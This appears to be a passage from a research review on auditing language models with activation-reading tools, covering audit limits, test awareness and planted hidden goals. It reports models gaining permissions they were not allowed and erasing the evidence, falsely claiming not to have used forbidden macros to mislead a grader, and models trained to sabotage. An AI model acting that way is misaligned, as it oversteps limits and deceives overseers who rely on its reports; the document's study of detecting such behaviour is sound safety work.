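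The lens did better than one might expect when an automated auditor used it. Gurnee and colleagues gave an agent 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, the agent did about as well with the lens as with a natural language autoencoder. It did worse with the lens on the language-switching case and on one in which the model gave an even number because it expected a reward. But the answers counted as correct came from the earlier study of natural language autoencoders, so the comparison favours the autoencoders, and the agent may have lost points where the lens was right.

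### Internal readings in release decisions

Bazzani and Mossing describe two findings from Anthropic's recent audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, explanations of its activations revealed cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the response mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain permissions it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence. Explanations of its activations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

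Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss a similar case from the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. The model had to complete a task without macros, which are short pieces of reusable code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader.

In both Mythos cases, the transcript alone showed that the model had broken a rule and covered it up. Only the claim about its motive came from the activations, and claims about motives are the hardest to check. Reconstruction is a weak check on them, and Denamganaï found that it stays weak even when an explanation contains four altered claims. It is therefore important to look for independent evidence, as Anthropic does, particularly when an explanation makes a model look more innocent than its actions do.

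Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include checks for unspoken awareness of being tested in future pre-release audits. These checks could show which safety tests a model recognizes as tests and whether a new version of a test is more convincing. For the reasons above, a low reading wouldn't show that the model believed a test was real.

### Why one discovery doesn't rule out others

An audit can find one problem and miss several. Suppose a model has five hidden problems and an audit has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The audit will find at least one 97% of the time but all five only 3% of the time. In the 2026 rerun, natural language autoencoders helped agents identify the root cause but didn't significantly increase the number of biases they found.

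Even for a model with planted secrets, the answer key is incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an auditing agent might find a real problem that isn't in the key. Researchers can use the key to check whether an auditor found what they planted, but they can't use it to rule out other hidden problems.

An audit that finds nothing can also be weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and an audit would find it 59% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.4%. If the audit would find the goal only 15% of the time, as in the rerun without training data, the chance falls only to about 8.6%. Both results assume that a real hidden goal would be as easy to find as a planted one.

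Anthropic has tested its full audit procedure, but only on an easy version of the problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated agent examined five models. They identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't accuse the two harmless ones. None of the saboteurs had learned to conceal what it was doing. A harder test would plant habits too automatic for the Jacobian lens to show, or facts that a verbalizer can't express.
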